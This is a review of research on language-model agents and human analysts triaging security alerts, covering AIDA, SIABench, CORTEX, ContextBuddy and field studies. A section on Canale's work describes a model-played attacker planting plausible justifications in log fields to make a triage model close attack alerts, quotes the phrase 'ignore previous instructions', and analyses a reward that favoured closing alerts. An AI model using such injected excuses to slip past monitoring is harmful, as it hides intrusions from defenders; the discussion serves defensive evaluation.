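4. The Judge decides. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires evidence of a benign explanation, or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can name it and order another round, up to a maximum of three.

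In one case, the alert recorded a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, took them for a script using a stolen password, and proposed escalation with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

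AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts in the set of 1,247, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five standard approaches, and only 12 of the alerts it sent were benign. It ran an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

### Which part of AIDA did the work?

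In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all of them benign alerts that the Strategist had proposed escalating. The Adversary and the Judge therefore cut false alarms from 43 to 12, but they did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed.

The researchers also removed components and reran the system on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and share of attacks caught.

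| Components | Who decides | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246 benign) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system caught as many attack alerts as the Strategist alone and raised four fewer false alarms, but it used five and a half times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and that largely determine what it costs to run. The difference in F1 between the two could be due to chance. The Judge was the only component whose removal made a statistically clear difference. In the version without it, the Adversary both challenged the proposal and decided the case.

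The Strategist's instructions partly explain why it did so much better than the five standard agents. The researchers told it that finding no related events is not evidence that an alert is benign, that a missed attack does much more harm than a needless escalation, and that for a scan, the contents of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. They adjusted these instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. The paper includes AIDA's instructions but not those of the standard agents, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the ledger and the Executor. A SOC could try the wording first, since that takes almost no effort.

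The runs with GPT-4.1 did not test the Judge's power to request missing evidence, because the Judge settled every case in the first round. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, the Judge ordered further rounds more often, and these corrected seven wrong proposals without overturning any correct ones. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, further rounds corrected 18 decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong. This limited evidence suggests that an extra round helps only if the model can interpret what it receives.

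### Two detection rules would have done as well

Almost all of these alerts could have been classified correctly without investigation. Two of the SIEM's rules, which fire when a web server answers requests with errors, raised 220 of the alerts in the test set, all attack-related. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest, without searching for anything, would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA caught 96.9% with 12 false alarms.

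The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one respect, because nobody could have confidently chosen those two rules before seeing the labels. On another network, broken links or a misconfigured program could trigger the same rules repeatedly. Still, the comparison shows that context could change the answer for very few alerts in the test set. Hardly any rule fires on both attacks and benign activity. The largest benign group, 433 successful mail logins, contains no attacks, and the two largest attack groups contain no benign alerts.

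Apart from web scanning, the test set has only five attack alerts, three from scans of a machine's services and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of the five, so AIDA's entire net improvement over Direct-Prompt came from web scanning. Three of AIDA's seven misses were alerts for which surrounding context matters most, because their log lines were identical to benign ones except for the time and process number.

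The evidence only partly supports the claim that AIDA makes triage reliable. The standard agents' failures look even worse than before, because the agents missed two-fifths of alerts that a two-line program could catch. AIDA shows that an agent can largely overcome these failures. But the main test cannot show that AIDA uses context to tell an attack from a legitimate event that triggers the same rule, as it would need to for the AnyDesk alert.

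AIDA's results on a second dataset are more encouraging. The dataset covers five days and includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Only 20 of its 337 alerts are attack-related. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. The paper does not break these alerts down by rule, so a simple lookup might have done well here too. With so few attack alerts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 76% to 99%.

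All these figures count alerts, and one attack can raise many, so missing 40% of attack alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks. In the main test, the intruder's search for web directories produced 126 alerts, and a SOC would have discovered it by escalating only a few of them. But AIDA dismissed every alert from the service scans, so that part of the intrusion would have gone unnoticed.

### When more of the evidence comes with the alert

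Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave their models far more information at the start. Their benchmark, SIABench, includes 135 triage alerts, each with a recording of the surrounding network traffic, typically about 10,000 packets. The agent has tools for examining the recording and has to say whether the alert is real.

GPT-5 correctly classified 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified 54 attacks and 73 false alarms, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 51 and 68. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, correctly classified 47 attacks but only 46 false alarms, so it would have escalated the other 34 false alarms.

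These scores are much better than those of the standard agents in ALERT-BENCH, but the task is also much easier. Each alert comes with the right recording, so the agent can't search in the wrong place. The researchers also separated benign from malicious traffic when they prepared the recordings, so a model could often answer correctly by noticing whether the file contained any attack, without working out whether the alert belonged to that attack.

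Eighty benign alerts are also too few to show how GPT-5 would perform in a SOC. A perfect score on 80 is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, if one alert in a thousand were an attack, only about 2.5% of the alerts GPT-5 escalated would be real attacks.

The other part of SIABench tests longer investigations, in which one finding leads to the next. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average case but got every question right in only 8 of 25 cases. Early mistakes led to later ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not answer any later questions about that file. Jajodia and colleagues supplied the files in these cases too, so the difficulty was in following the evidence rather than locating it.

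Agents that search a whole company's records face both difficulties. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulates two companies with hundreds of thousands of events, including harmless late-night sessions and logins by travelling employees. The agents tested found 82–88% of the addresses, domains and other indicators that belonged to an attack, but 28–39% of the indicators they reported did not belong to it. All 74 scenarios are attacks, so the benchmark does not directly measure dismissals. The results suggest, however, that an agent investigating a benign alert might collect enough irrelevant detail to make it look suspicious.

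### CORTEX: when the playbook decides what silence means

A SOC can also decide in advance which searches to run. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built by researchers at George Mason University and the vendor Fluency Security. One agent assigns the alert to a type, such as a new user account or a risky login. Other agents follow a playbook for that type, which specifies the records to look up, and a final agent combines the results. CORTEX escalates the alert if any playbook calls for it.

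The test data came from several thousand real investigations, which is a strength. CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. The median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to two and a half minutes.

Wei and colleagues also report a fall in the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but this figure is hard to interpret because they define it as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, read literally, describes wrongly dismissed alerts. Their measures include the share of real cases caught, but they do not report it, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether CORTEX misses fewer attacks.

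Some of the playbooks have the empty-search problem. When an alert concerns a new or changed user account, an agent looks it up and escalates only if the account has administrator rights. If the lookup finds no record, the playbook sets the account's status to "Unknown" and does not escalate. The playbook for guest accounts works the same way, but the one for changes to login methods escalates if the user's record is missing. CORTEX also has a label for alerts with insufficient evidence, "Undetermined", but treats those alerts as needing no action.

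A SOC can at least read and change these rules. That is harder when a language model has learned the same behaviour, because nobody wrote the rule down.

### Ninety per cent of false alarms closed, and some attacks with them

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts whole attacks as well as alerts. The study simulates a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Conventional software combines weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decides which alerts analysts should see. The model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and machines involved, such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status, so it doesn't have to search for anything.

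Over a day and a half, the conventional software raised 49 false alarms and detected 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap Google model, then closed 45 of the false alarms, and the larger Gemini 4 closed 44. But of the 59 alerts that showed the model an event from an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. Some of these attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left after flash-lite's decisions, and 12 had none after Gemini 4's. A SOC that closed such alerts without human review would miss those attacks unless somebody audited the dismissals.

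Without background information about people and machines, flash-lite passed 21% of the 73 attacks to an analyst, down from 30% with it, or about seven fewer attacks. False alarms did not change.

Canale also let the models search for evidence themselves. Gemini 4 then lost 9 detected attacks instead of 12 but let through 14 false alarms instead of 5. Flash-lite changed in the same direction, keeping about 12 more attacks and 24 more false alarms. The models may have judged the alerts better or just escalated more readily. Either way, the change is worthwhile if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

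| System | Evidence supplied with the alert | Evidence the system had to find | Attack alerts dismissed | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, GPT-4.1 | None | All, from a SIEM | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| AIDA, GPT-4.1 | None | All, from a SIEM | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
| SIABench agent, GPT-5 | Recording of the relevant traffic | The signs of attack within it | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
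| Canale's triage, Gemini 4 | Up to 25 events and background | None | 21 of 59 | 5 of 49 |
| CORTEX | Alert record with risk scores | Records named in a playbook | Not reported | Not reported |

Supplying the evidence did not make a system reliable. Gemini 4 is much newer than GPT-4.1 and did not have to search for evidence, yet it dismissed more than a third of the attack alerts. Canale wrote the harmless activity to resemble the attacks, whereas most attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from conspicuous scans. The kind of alert tested may matter more than the choice of model, so the rows are not a ranking.

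### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's remedy was to restrict the model's authority. In the recommended version, the conventional software gives each alert a risk score, and those scoring 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. Some rare and severe signals also bypass the model. The model can close any other alert only if it labels the alert benign with at least 90% confidence.

In three simulated two-day periods, this system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It still closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new periods, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions. These results are closer to a best case than a forecast, because every system in the simulation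 keeps logs and attacks are far more common than in a real company.

A confidence requirement works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, and every training example gave 90% confidence. The model learned to give 90% for every answer, so the requirement didn't stop any of them.

After further training by reward, the share of attack alerts that model closed, among types it had not seen in training, rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. The reward may explain the rise. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Escalating an alert to an analyst gained half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was a false alarm. If p is the chance of an attack, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and escalating scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever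 p is below 40%. The reward in the Data61 system had a similar flaw, with a threshold of about 36%. Canale treats the reward explanation as a hypothesis, and making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger helped in one run but not in another.

An intruder can also supply false context. Canale had a second model play an attacker who could write text in fields that a real intruder controls, such as a program's name or the reason given for using special access. The attacker saw only whether the triage model closed the case, and could then try again. Among the cases that flash-lite had not already closed, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

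Crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. The successful texts were ordinary excuses, such as a debugging session "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (site reliability engineering, the team that keeps systems running) or a ticket number in the justification field. Canale instructed the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but that doesn't reveal whether a ticket is real. To find out, the model would have to check a record that the intruder cannot edit. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving AIDA access to change-management records to help explain legitimate activity that the logs cannot, but in their tests it had access only to the SIEM and a list of machines.

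## Does help in choosing context make people classify intrusions better?

In the suggestion design, software only suggests facts for the analyst to check. An analyst who checks the right facts should miss fewer attacks and spend less time on irrelevant facts. The few experiments that have tested this with people mostly found some improvement, but the experiments were small, and in most of them something other than the suggestions could explain the result.

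### How ContextBuddy learns what to suggest

*ContextBuddy* (Singh et al., 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which context an analyst should look at for a given alert. The context is mainly measurements of the network traffic behind the alert, such as how long a connection lasted or how much data it carried, and these are sorted into groups. The assistant learns from the groups earlier analysts chose to look at and recommends groups for the next alert.

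In the experiments, the earlier analysts were programs. The method has four steps.

1. A reinforcement-learning agent plays the analyst. It requests groups of features and then labels the alert as benign or an attack.
2. The agent's requests become a record of how an "analyst" investigates each alert.
3. ContextBuddy trains on this record by imitation learning, which teaches a program to make the choice that a demonstrator made in the same situation.
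4. For a new alert, ContextBuddy either suggests a selection of context once or makes suggestions over several rounds, as the analyst sees more.

The simulated analyst's task is a sequential decision problem. The state is what the agent knows so far, which grows with each group it requests. Its actions are to request another group or give a label. The reward depends on whether the label is right and, to a smaller extent, on the requests. Each request subtracts 0.02 from the reward and adds 0.2 if it is new.

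The bonus is ten times the charge, so each new request adds 0.18 to the agent's reward whether or not it helps with the label, and opening five new groups adds 0.9. Under the value-of-information rule, by contrast, a request is worthwhile only if it improves the decision enough to outweigh the charge. Designers sometimes add a bonus like this to stop a learning agent from settling into labelling every case immediately, and it may have done so here. But because of the bonus, the agents' behaviour is weak evidence of how much context an alert needs.

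The bonus probably affects only how many requests the agent makes. Every new group earns the same bonus, so the agent has no reason to prefer a useless group to a useful one, and it may still choose sensibly what to look at first. An assistant that imitates the agent could therefore learn to request context in a reasonable order but judge poorly when to stop. Stopping matters a great deal in a SOC, because suggesting context is meant to save the analyst from reading all of it.

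### Accepting a suggestion when confidence rises

Singh and colleagues first tested ContextBuddy on simulated analysts, using UNSW-NB15 and a similar public dataset, HIKARI-2021. A simulated analyst accepted a suggestion if the added context raised its confidence in its label. With this help, the simulated analysts' F1 scores rose by 2.5% on HIKARI-2021 and 9% on UNSW-NB15. False negatives fell by 1.5% and 10%, respectively, and false positives stayed below 1%.

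The acceptance rule also reversed roughly 15 correct labels. It cannot avoid this because it checks only whether the agent has become more confident. Suppose the agent rightly labels an alert benign with 60% confidence, then sees a feature that resembles an attack and becomes 75% confident that the alert is malicious. The rule accepts the new, wrong label. These reversals are few compared with the overall gain, but any that changed "attack" to "benign" matter most. A SOC using such a rule could require a much larger rise in confidence before accepting a change to "benign".

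In this simulation, programs both requested the information and made the decisions. Every request returned an accurate copy of the record from a dataset. The dataset contains nothing like a change ticket or a server owner's memory, so choosing better among its traffic measurements would not settle the AnyDesk alert.

### Thirteen people, four alerts at a time

In the second experiment, 13 participants, nearly all without experience of intrusion detection, labelled four alerts in each of three conditions, giving 52 decisions per condition. They worked first without ContextBuddy's help. In the other two conditions, they had either a one-time selection of context or ContextBuddy's suggestions, to which they could add context of their own.

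| Condition | Correct labels (of 52) | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 34 | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| One-time selection | 45 | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Option to add context | 34 | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

With the one-time selection, participants gave 11 more correct labels than with no help and took 24% less time. Singh and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant. Participants with the one-time selection also did better than the assistant alone, which scored 75%, equivalent to 39 of 52. When participants could add context, the whole advantage disappeared and they did worse than the assistant alone.

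When novices could look for more context, they took 41 seconds longer than with the one-time selection, and the extra reading apparently made them worse at classifying intrusions. Perhaps they shouldn't be allowed to look for more, but the experiment can't establish that.

The condition with the option to add context always came last and always used its own set of four alerts. Each set contained one alert of each type, and the false-positive alert in the last set was harder than its counterparts. Thirteen people labelled each alert, so one alert accounts for 13 of the 52 decisions in each condition. Participants made 11 fewer correct decisions with the option to add context than in the other assisted condition. The harder alert could explain that entire gap if 11 more people got it wrong than got its easier counterpart wrong, in which case the option to add context did no harm. Participants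 may also have been tired by the last condition, although practice should have helped them.

For the same reason, ContextBuddy may have helped even once people could add context, although the scores were identical at 65.4%. Without ContextBuddy, people might have scored lower on the harder set.

The gain from the one-time selection is hard to interpret for a different reason. That condition hid all the features ContextBuddy had not selected, so the gain could have come from better context, less context, or both. A novice facing a long list of unfamiliar measurements might improve with any short list. To test whether ContextBuddy's choices mattered, the researchers would have needed another condition with an equally short list, picked at random or by a simple ranking. The shorter list explains the time saved even more easily, because participants had less to read.

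A SOC could also hardly hide features from its analysts, because they can search the SIEM for whatever the assistant left out. They should be able to do so, since an assistant that imitates past investigations may omit the measurement that reveals a new kind of attack. The condition that let people add context is therefore closer to real work, but it is the one with no measured benefit.

Even if all 52 decisions in each condition were independent, the improvement of 21 percentage points would be compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 5 to 37 points. The decisions weren't independent, because the same people labelled the same few alerts. A test across 13 people can show that similar people would probably do better again on alerts like these, but four alerts per condition are far too few to represent what a SOC receives.

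A better experiment would show each participant alerts from one common pool, in random order, with each alert appearing equally often in every condition. The researchers would also record which features people added and whether they changed their label afterwards. This would let them compare how people classified the same alert with and without the extra context.

### A checklist at a working SOC

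Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested something similar without AI in *'Give Me Structure'*. They recruited ten newly hired junior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, and each investigated 80 alerts. Five followed a 13-step process arranged under the four kinds of context introduced earlier, from relevance indicators to attack evidence. The process lists what to look up but leaves the decision to the analyst. The other five investigated in their usual way.

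A senior analyst had independently labelled 50 of the 200 alerts, including all 22 from attacks that the researchers had injected. On those 50 alerts, the analysts with the checklist were right 92% of the time and the others 82%. The difference came entirely from attack alerts, which the checklist group recognised in 39 of 44 attempts (89%) and the other group in 29 of 44 (66%). Each group correctly dismissed benign alerts in 53 of 56 attempts.

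The analysts' written reasons suggest how the checklist helped. Those without it typically dismissed an alert after a single step. One dismissed an alert about a known backdoor because the connection contained only ten packets, which was "below 50". The researchers later learned that analysts used 50 as a cut-off for password-guessing attacks on SSH, a remote-login service, so it was irrelevant to this alert. Two analysts without the checklist wrongly dismissed another alert, for possible Dridex malware, which came from a type of rule that the analysts considered unreliable. The checklist required analysts to look at surrounding alerts, and those who used it found that the same outside address had also triggered the backdoor alert. One of them remarked that rules of this type are "never interesting for us" but escalated the alert anyway.

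The checklist also led an analyst to escalate a benign alert, an error that the AI agents discussed earlier seldom made. The analyst could not see how a machine had behaved after a scan and wanted a senior colleague to check the alert. Escalating it was the safer way to treat missing evidence.

The main weakness is that Kersten and colleagues did not assign analysts to the groups at random. The first five recruits received the checklist and in-depth training on how to use it, while the next five received only the SOC's ordinary training. The checklist group also had to write down a finding for every step. The improvement could have come from the checklist, the training, the written findings or a stronger first batch of recruits. Two analysts in the group without the checklist accounted for nine of its 15 missed attack alerts. The other three caught 79%, and counting only them would cut the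 gap between the groups from 23 percentage points to 10. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between individual analysts, but with five people in each group, the test could easily have missed them.

### When a tool offers the same checklist

In a later study, *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) did use random assignment. They built the checklist into the SIEM screen, in the four-tab form described earlier, and gave three alerts to students on a cybersecurity master's course from which the SOC recruits some of its analysts. The analysis covers 54 students, 24 with the tool and 30 without it.

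The first alert recorded a failed scan, which 88% of students with the tool and 77% of those without it correctly dismissed. On the third and hardest alert, also benign, the figures were 63% and 37%. The second alert was the only real attack, in which malware was contacting the intruder's server. Students with the tool recognised this attack less often (67%) than those without it (83%).

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 180 people to reliably detect a difference as large as the one on the attack alert. The results give no evidence that the tool helps people spot attacks, which was the checklist's main benefit in the earlier experiment, but they don't show that it hides attacks either. If anything, the pattern is reversed, since people did better on benign alerts and worse on the attack when they used the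 tool.

The students' answers about the attack help explain this. Of the eight who misclassified the alert with the tool, five had noted a key fact, that the intruder's machine had connected to the victim's. Only one of the five who misclassified it without the tool had noted this. So most students who erred with the tool had found the relevant context but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Kersten and colleagues suggest that some students did not understand what this SOC considers worth escalating. That seems plausible, since the students had received 90 minutes of instruction two days earlier, while the SOC's analysts learn its rules on the job.

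The tool did not slow the students down, and those who used it finished the first alert sooner. Four of the SOC's own junior analysts also tried it, and each labelled nine of ten alerts correctly, but there was no comparison group. One of their errors came from a ready-made search that covered only 30 minutes on either side of the alert. The analyst found no relevant activity in the 30 minutes after the alert and concluded that nothing had happened, which shows that a tool's default settings can lead people to miss evidence.

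### Novices and a language model

A language model can list the facts worth checking, but it can also analyse them and offer an opinion, which makes it harder to tell whether the context or the opinion changed someone's mind. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied this with people in the role of analyst, which GPT-4 had played in the earlier test of A²C.

The intrusion experiment had 24 participants who were studying or researching cybersecurity. None worked as a security analyst or had hands-on experience of the task. Each labelled two samples of network traffic without help, then two new ones with GPT-4's help. Half the samples were attacks. GPT-4 and the participant both had a file of labelled past samples, and the participant could ask it questions or request an analysis before deciding. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat every sample as an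 intrusion unless there was enough evidence that it was normal.

In a second experiment, 34 people from more varied backgrounds judged six emails, three alone and three with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Half the emails were phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages meant to steal information.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Share of attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | GPT-4 alone | 100% | 50.0% |
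| Intrusion | People alone | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Intrusion | People with GPT-4 | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Phishing | Llama 2 alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| Phishing | People alone | 72.7% | 91.2% |
| Phishing | People with Llama 2 | 76.6% | 94.2% |

On intrusions, people with GPT-4 found more attacks than people or GPT-4 did alone. Tariq and colleagues think that telling GPT-4 to be suspicious probably contributed. But GPT-4 alone missed half the attacks and raised no false alarms, so it was not quick to flag attacks. It may have helped more by explaining the data, which the participants could then interpret.

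These percentages are based on few decisions. With help, participants found 18 of 24 attacks. The 58.5% without help matches 24 of 41, but the unaided phase included only 24 such decisions, because each of the 24 participants saw one attack. The other 17 were probably first answers that participants gave in the assisted phase before they consulted GPT-4. The rise from 24 of 41 to 18 of 24 could easily be due to chance. Everyone also worked alone first, so they had some practice before they got help, and they saw different samples in the two phases.

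Changes to a label on the same sample are better evidence, because neither practice nor an easier sample can explain them. Participants replaced a wrong label with GPT-4's correct one in 14 of the 48 intrusion cases and a correct label with a wrong one in five, a net gain of nine correct labels, or 19 percentage points. The help therefore probably improved the labels on these samples, although in six other cases participants kept a wrong label when GPT-4 had the right answer.

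Five spoiled labels is a worrying number given how rarely GPT-4 was wrong. Its responses were correct 56% of the time, inconclusive 31% and wrong 13%. If each of the 48 sessions counts once, it was wrong about six times, which suggests that people seldom resisted its wrong answers. One participant who did resist had thought a sample was an intrusion, while GPT-4 labelled it normal despite pointing out some suspicious values. The participant noticed the conflict and kept the original view.

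In the phishing experiment, people were much more likely to follow Llama 2's advice when it was worded definitely (a regression coefficient of 1.57, or nearly five times the odds). This helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. Definite wording would therefore be a poor guide for an analyst unless the model used it only when it had good evidence.

Participants asked different kinds of questions in the two experiments. About half of the questions about phishing emails simply asked for a classification, but only one participant asked for one with network traffic. The others asked GPT-4 to analyse the data, look for anomalies or run a statistical model, and more than half of their questions mentioned a particular feature, such as a port number. People who did not know how to read the data were thus using the model to obtain context, although it could only draw on the sample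 and the file of past cases. One phishing participant wanted to ask whether the sender belonged to the organisation, which the email could not show. Another suggested that "the AI should also seek information from the human". The experiment did not test that design, as the model only answered people's questions and left the decision to them.

### What happened when the help stopped

An assistant could improve people's work while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, once it is gone. The intrusion experiment can't be used to test this because participants always worked alone first. Only the phishing experiment took the help away from some participants. Tariq and colleagues randomly assigned people to start either alone or with the model, then switched them after three emails.

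People who started with the model's help kept improving after they lost it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they had learned from the model. But people who started alone also improved over the six emails, and no group did all six without help, so practice may explain the improvement. On every email, people who had the model's help did better than people who didn't, so whatever the first group had learned did not fully replace that help.

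The whole session took about half an hour. Performance did not suddenly collapse when the help was removed, but so short a session can't show how well an analyst who has relied on an assistant for months would investigate an alert without it.

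## What do working analysts do when the AI says it is uncertain?

When an AI agent can't determine whether an alert is harmless, an analyst may already know because they have seen the same activity on that network many times. The best record of how analysts respond comes from a university SOC, where they usually closed such alerts as benign and seldom gave the agent the missing information.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at this SOC, which employs students as tier-1 analysts. Two doctoral researchers worked regular shifts alongside them and built an agent to take over the repetitive part of the job. In the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues. The study covers the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through the agent between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six ran 100 of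 the tickets.

### An agent that drafts the report

The analyst gives a ticket number to the agent, a language model running on the SOC's own hardware. As an analyst would, the agent checks the outside address with reputation services, finds the internal machine in the SIEM, and looks up the device and its owner in the university's records. It can only read these systems, so it cannot block an address, disable an account or close a ticket. It drafts a report containing a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. Before filing the final report, the analyst can inspect every search, question the agent, add context, or change its instructions and run the case again.

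Software gathered most of the context, and a person made the decision. The 40 uncertain verdicts came in finished drafts, so the analyst could close the ticket without answering any questions.

An earlier version relied more on people. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a pilot whose printed instructions told the agent to write a search, then wait for a person to run it and supply the result. That is a request for context, but the person was only carrying data between systems. In the pilot's worked example, the agent already ran these searches itself.

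### Forty uncertain drafts

The table compares the agent's verdicts with the analysts' final ones. Banstola and colleagues report most of these counts, and the rest follow from their totals.

| Agent's draft | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. It fires when a machine contacts a domain typical of Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a computer inside a network reachable from outside. Intruders use these tunnels to control machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew tunnels were common on this campus, but the agent had no tool to find this out. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the problem was a missing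 base rate rather than bad reasoning.

That explains the agent's doubt, but a base rate can't show whether a particular tunnel is harmless. The sample alert in the paper includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is expected. The device's owner could have answered, and the agent had access to ownership records. The paper describes analysts relying on their familiarity with tunnels, not checking each one with its owner. With the costs in the earlier worked example, dismissing an alert is right only if its chance of being an attack is below 2.9%. To be confident that tunnel alerts fall below that threshold, a SOC would need to have checked about 100 tunnels and found every one harmless. Having closed 100 tunnel alerts as benign would not establish this. At least one analyst was less relaxed about tunnels and told the agent to recommend blocking the service.

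Other SOCs have the same problem with local knowledge. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. That case is easier to fix because a SOC can give the agent its backup schedule, whereas a university is unlikely to have a list of its students' tunnels.

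On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. These are probably the same 26 tickets as in the table, judging by the researchers' definition of this edit. Anyone who later reads such a report will see a benign verdict with evidence attached, but unless the analyst wrote down the reason, they won't know that the evidence was inconclusive and that the analyst relied on their own knowledge to decide the case.

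On 12 tickets, analysts also added by hand details of a device, user or network message that the agent's tools had failed to find. But after starting the investigation, they messaged the agent on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They most often asked for raw evidence (six tickets) or a different format (five). They supplied missing data on four tickets and local context on three. As local context, one analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's domain was "not malicious", a rule that would be dangerous if an intruder took over a university machine.

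An analyst's follow-up message can correct the agent's mistake. In the pilot, the agent labelled an alert for a database attack as malicious, largely because of the alert's wording and the reputation of the outside address. One of the researchers, working as an analyst, supplied no new facts but told the agent to examine the traffic. The suspicious text turned out to be part of the filename of an ordinary image, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

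Most analysts apparently found it easier to correct the report than to correct the agent. An analyst who knows the answer gains little by waiting for a new draft, so this is sensible for one ticket, but it wastes effort over many because the agent will mark the next tunnel as uncertain too. Analysts could edit the agent's standing instructions, but an instruction to treat tunnels as normal would also apply to an intruder's tunnel.

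### Why analysts kept the content more often than the verdict

Analysts reused all or part of the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). The figures differ because an analyst can accept the evidence and still draw a different conclusion. In 20 of the 63 drafts that analysts used in part, the main change was dropping the recommended action.

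The figures for verdicts and recommendations make the agent's judgement look more useful than it was. They include the 38 benign drafts, which analysts always accepted and which recommended no action to reject. Among the other 70 drafts, analysts agreed with the verdict on 34 and kept the recommendation on 36, about half each. When the agent was uncertain, analysts kept its recommendation on only 16 of 40 tickets.

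A rejected recommendation doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. In two cases, somebody had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. The agent also labelled seven alerts malicious that the analyst labelled benign. In four of them, they disagreed because the agent relied on a match with a known attack pattern, while the analyst saw that the firewall had blocked the traffic. Whether blocked traffic counts as an attack depends on the SOC's policy on failed attempts.

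Banstola and colleagues also measured how much of each draft's wording reached the final report. The median was 96.7%, but this measure is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checked the draft. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored around 50%, because both texts named the same addresses and devices. The software gives 100% if every word in one text also appears in the other, so an analyst could delete both the draft's expression of doubt and its recommendation without lowering the score. Changing "malicious" to "benign" might alter one word in a long report. Analysts who rejected the recommendation had a median score of 94.2%, only three points below those who kept it.

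Layout seems to affect the score much more. Drafts written under the agent's original instructions had a median score of 69.8%. The researchers then offered revised instructions that changed only the report's layout, and the median rose to 94.2%. Drafts written under analysts' personal instructions scored 98.2%. The comparison is rough because different people used the three versions on different tickets. A careful analyst who pastes all of a good draft would also produce the same score as a careless analyst who pastes all of a bad one.

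### Seeing the original evidence

At first, the agent reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The analysts' own reports always included screenshots of the sources, so the researchers added software that opens the page behind each lookup and captures an image of it. The agent's language model could produce only text, so it could have invented a sentence about a search result but not the image.

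Banstola and colleagues saw their largest rise in use after this change. The agent handled almost none of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four weeks they measured. Screenshots probably helped, but only three of the 108 tickets predated them, too few for a useful comparison. Analysts' personal instructions and the new layout may also have contributed. Because reports had to include screenshots anyway, the change saved analysts work, whether or not it made them trust the agent more.

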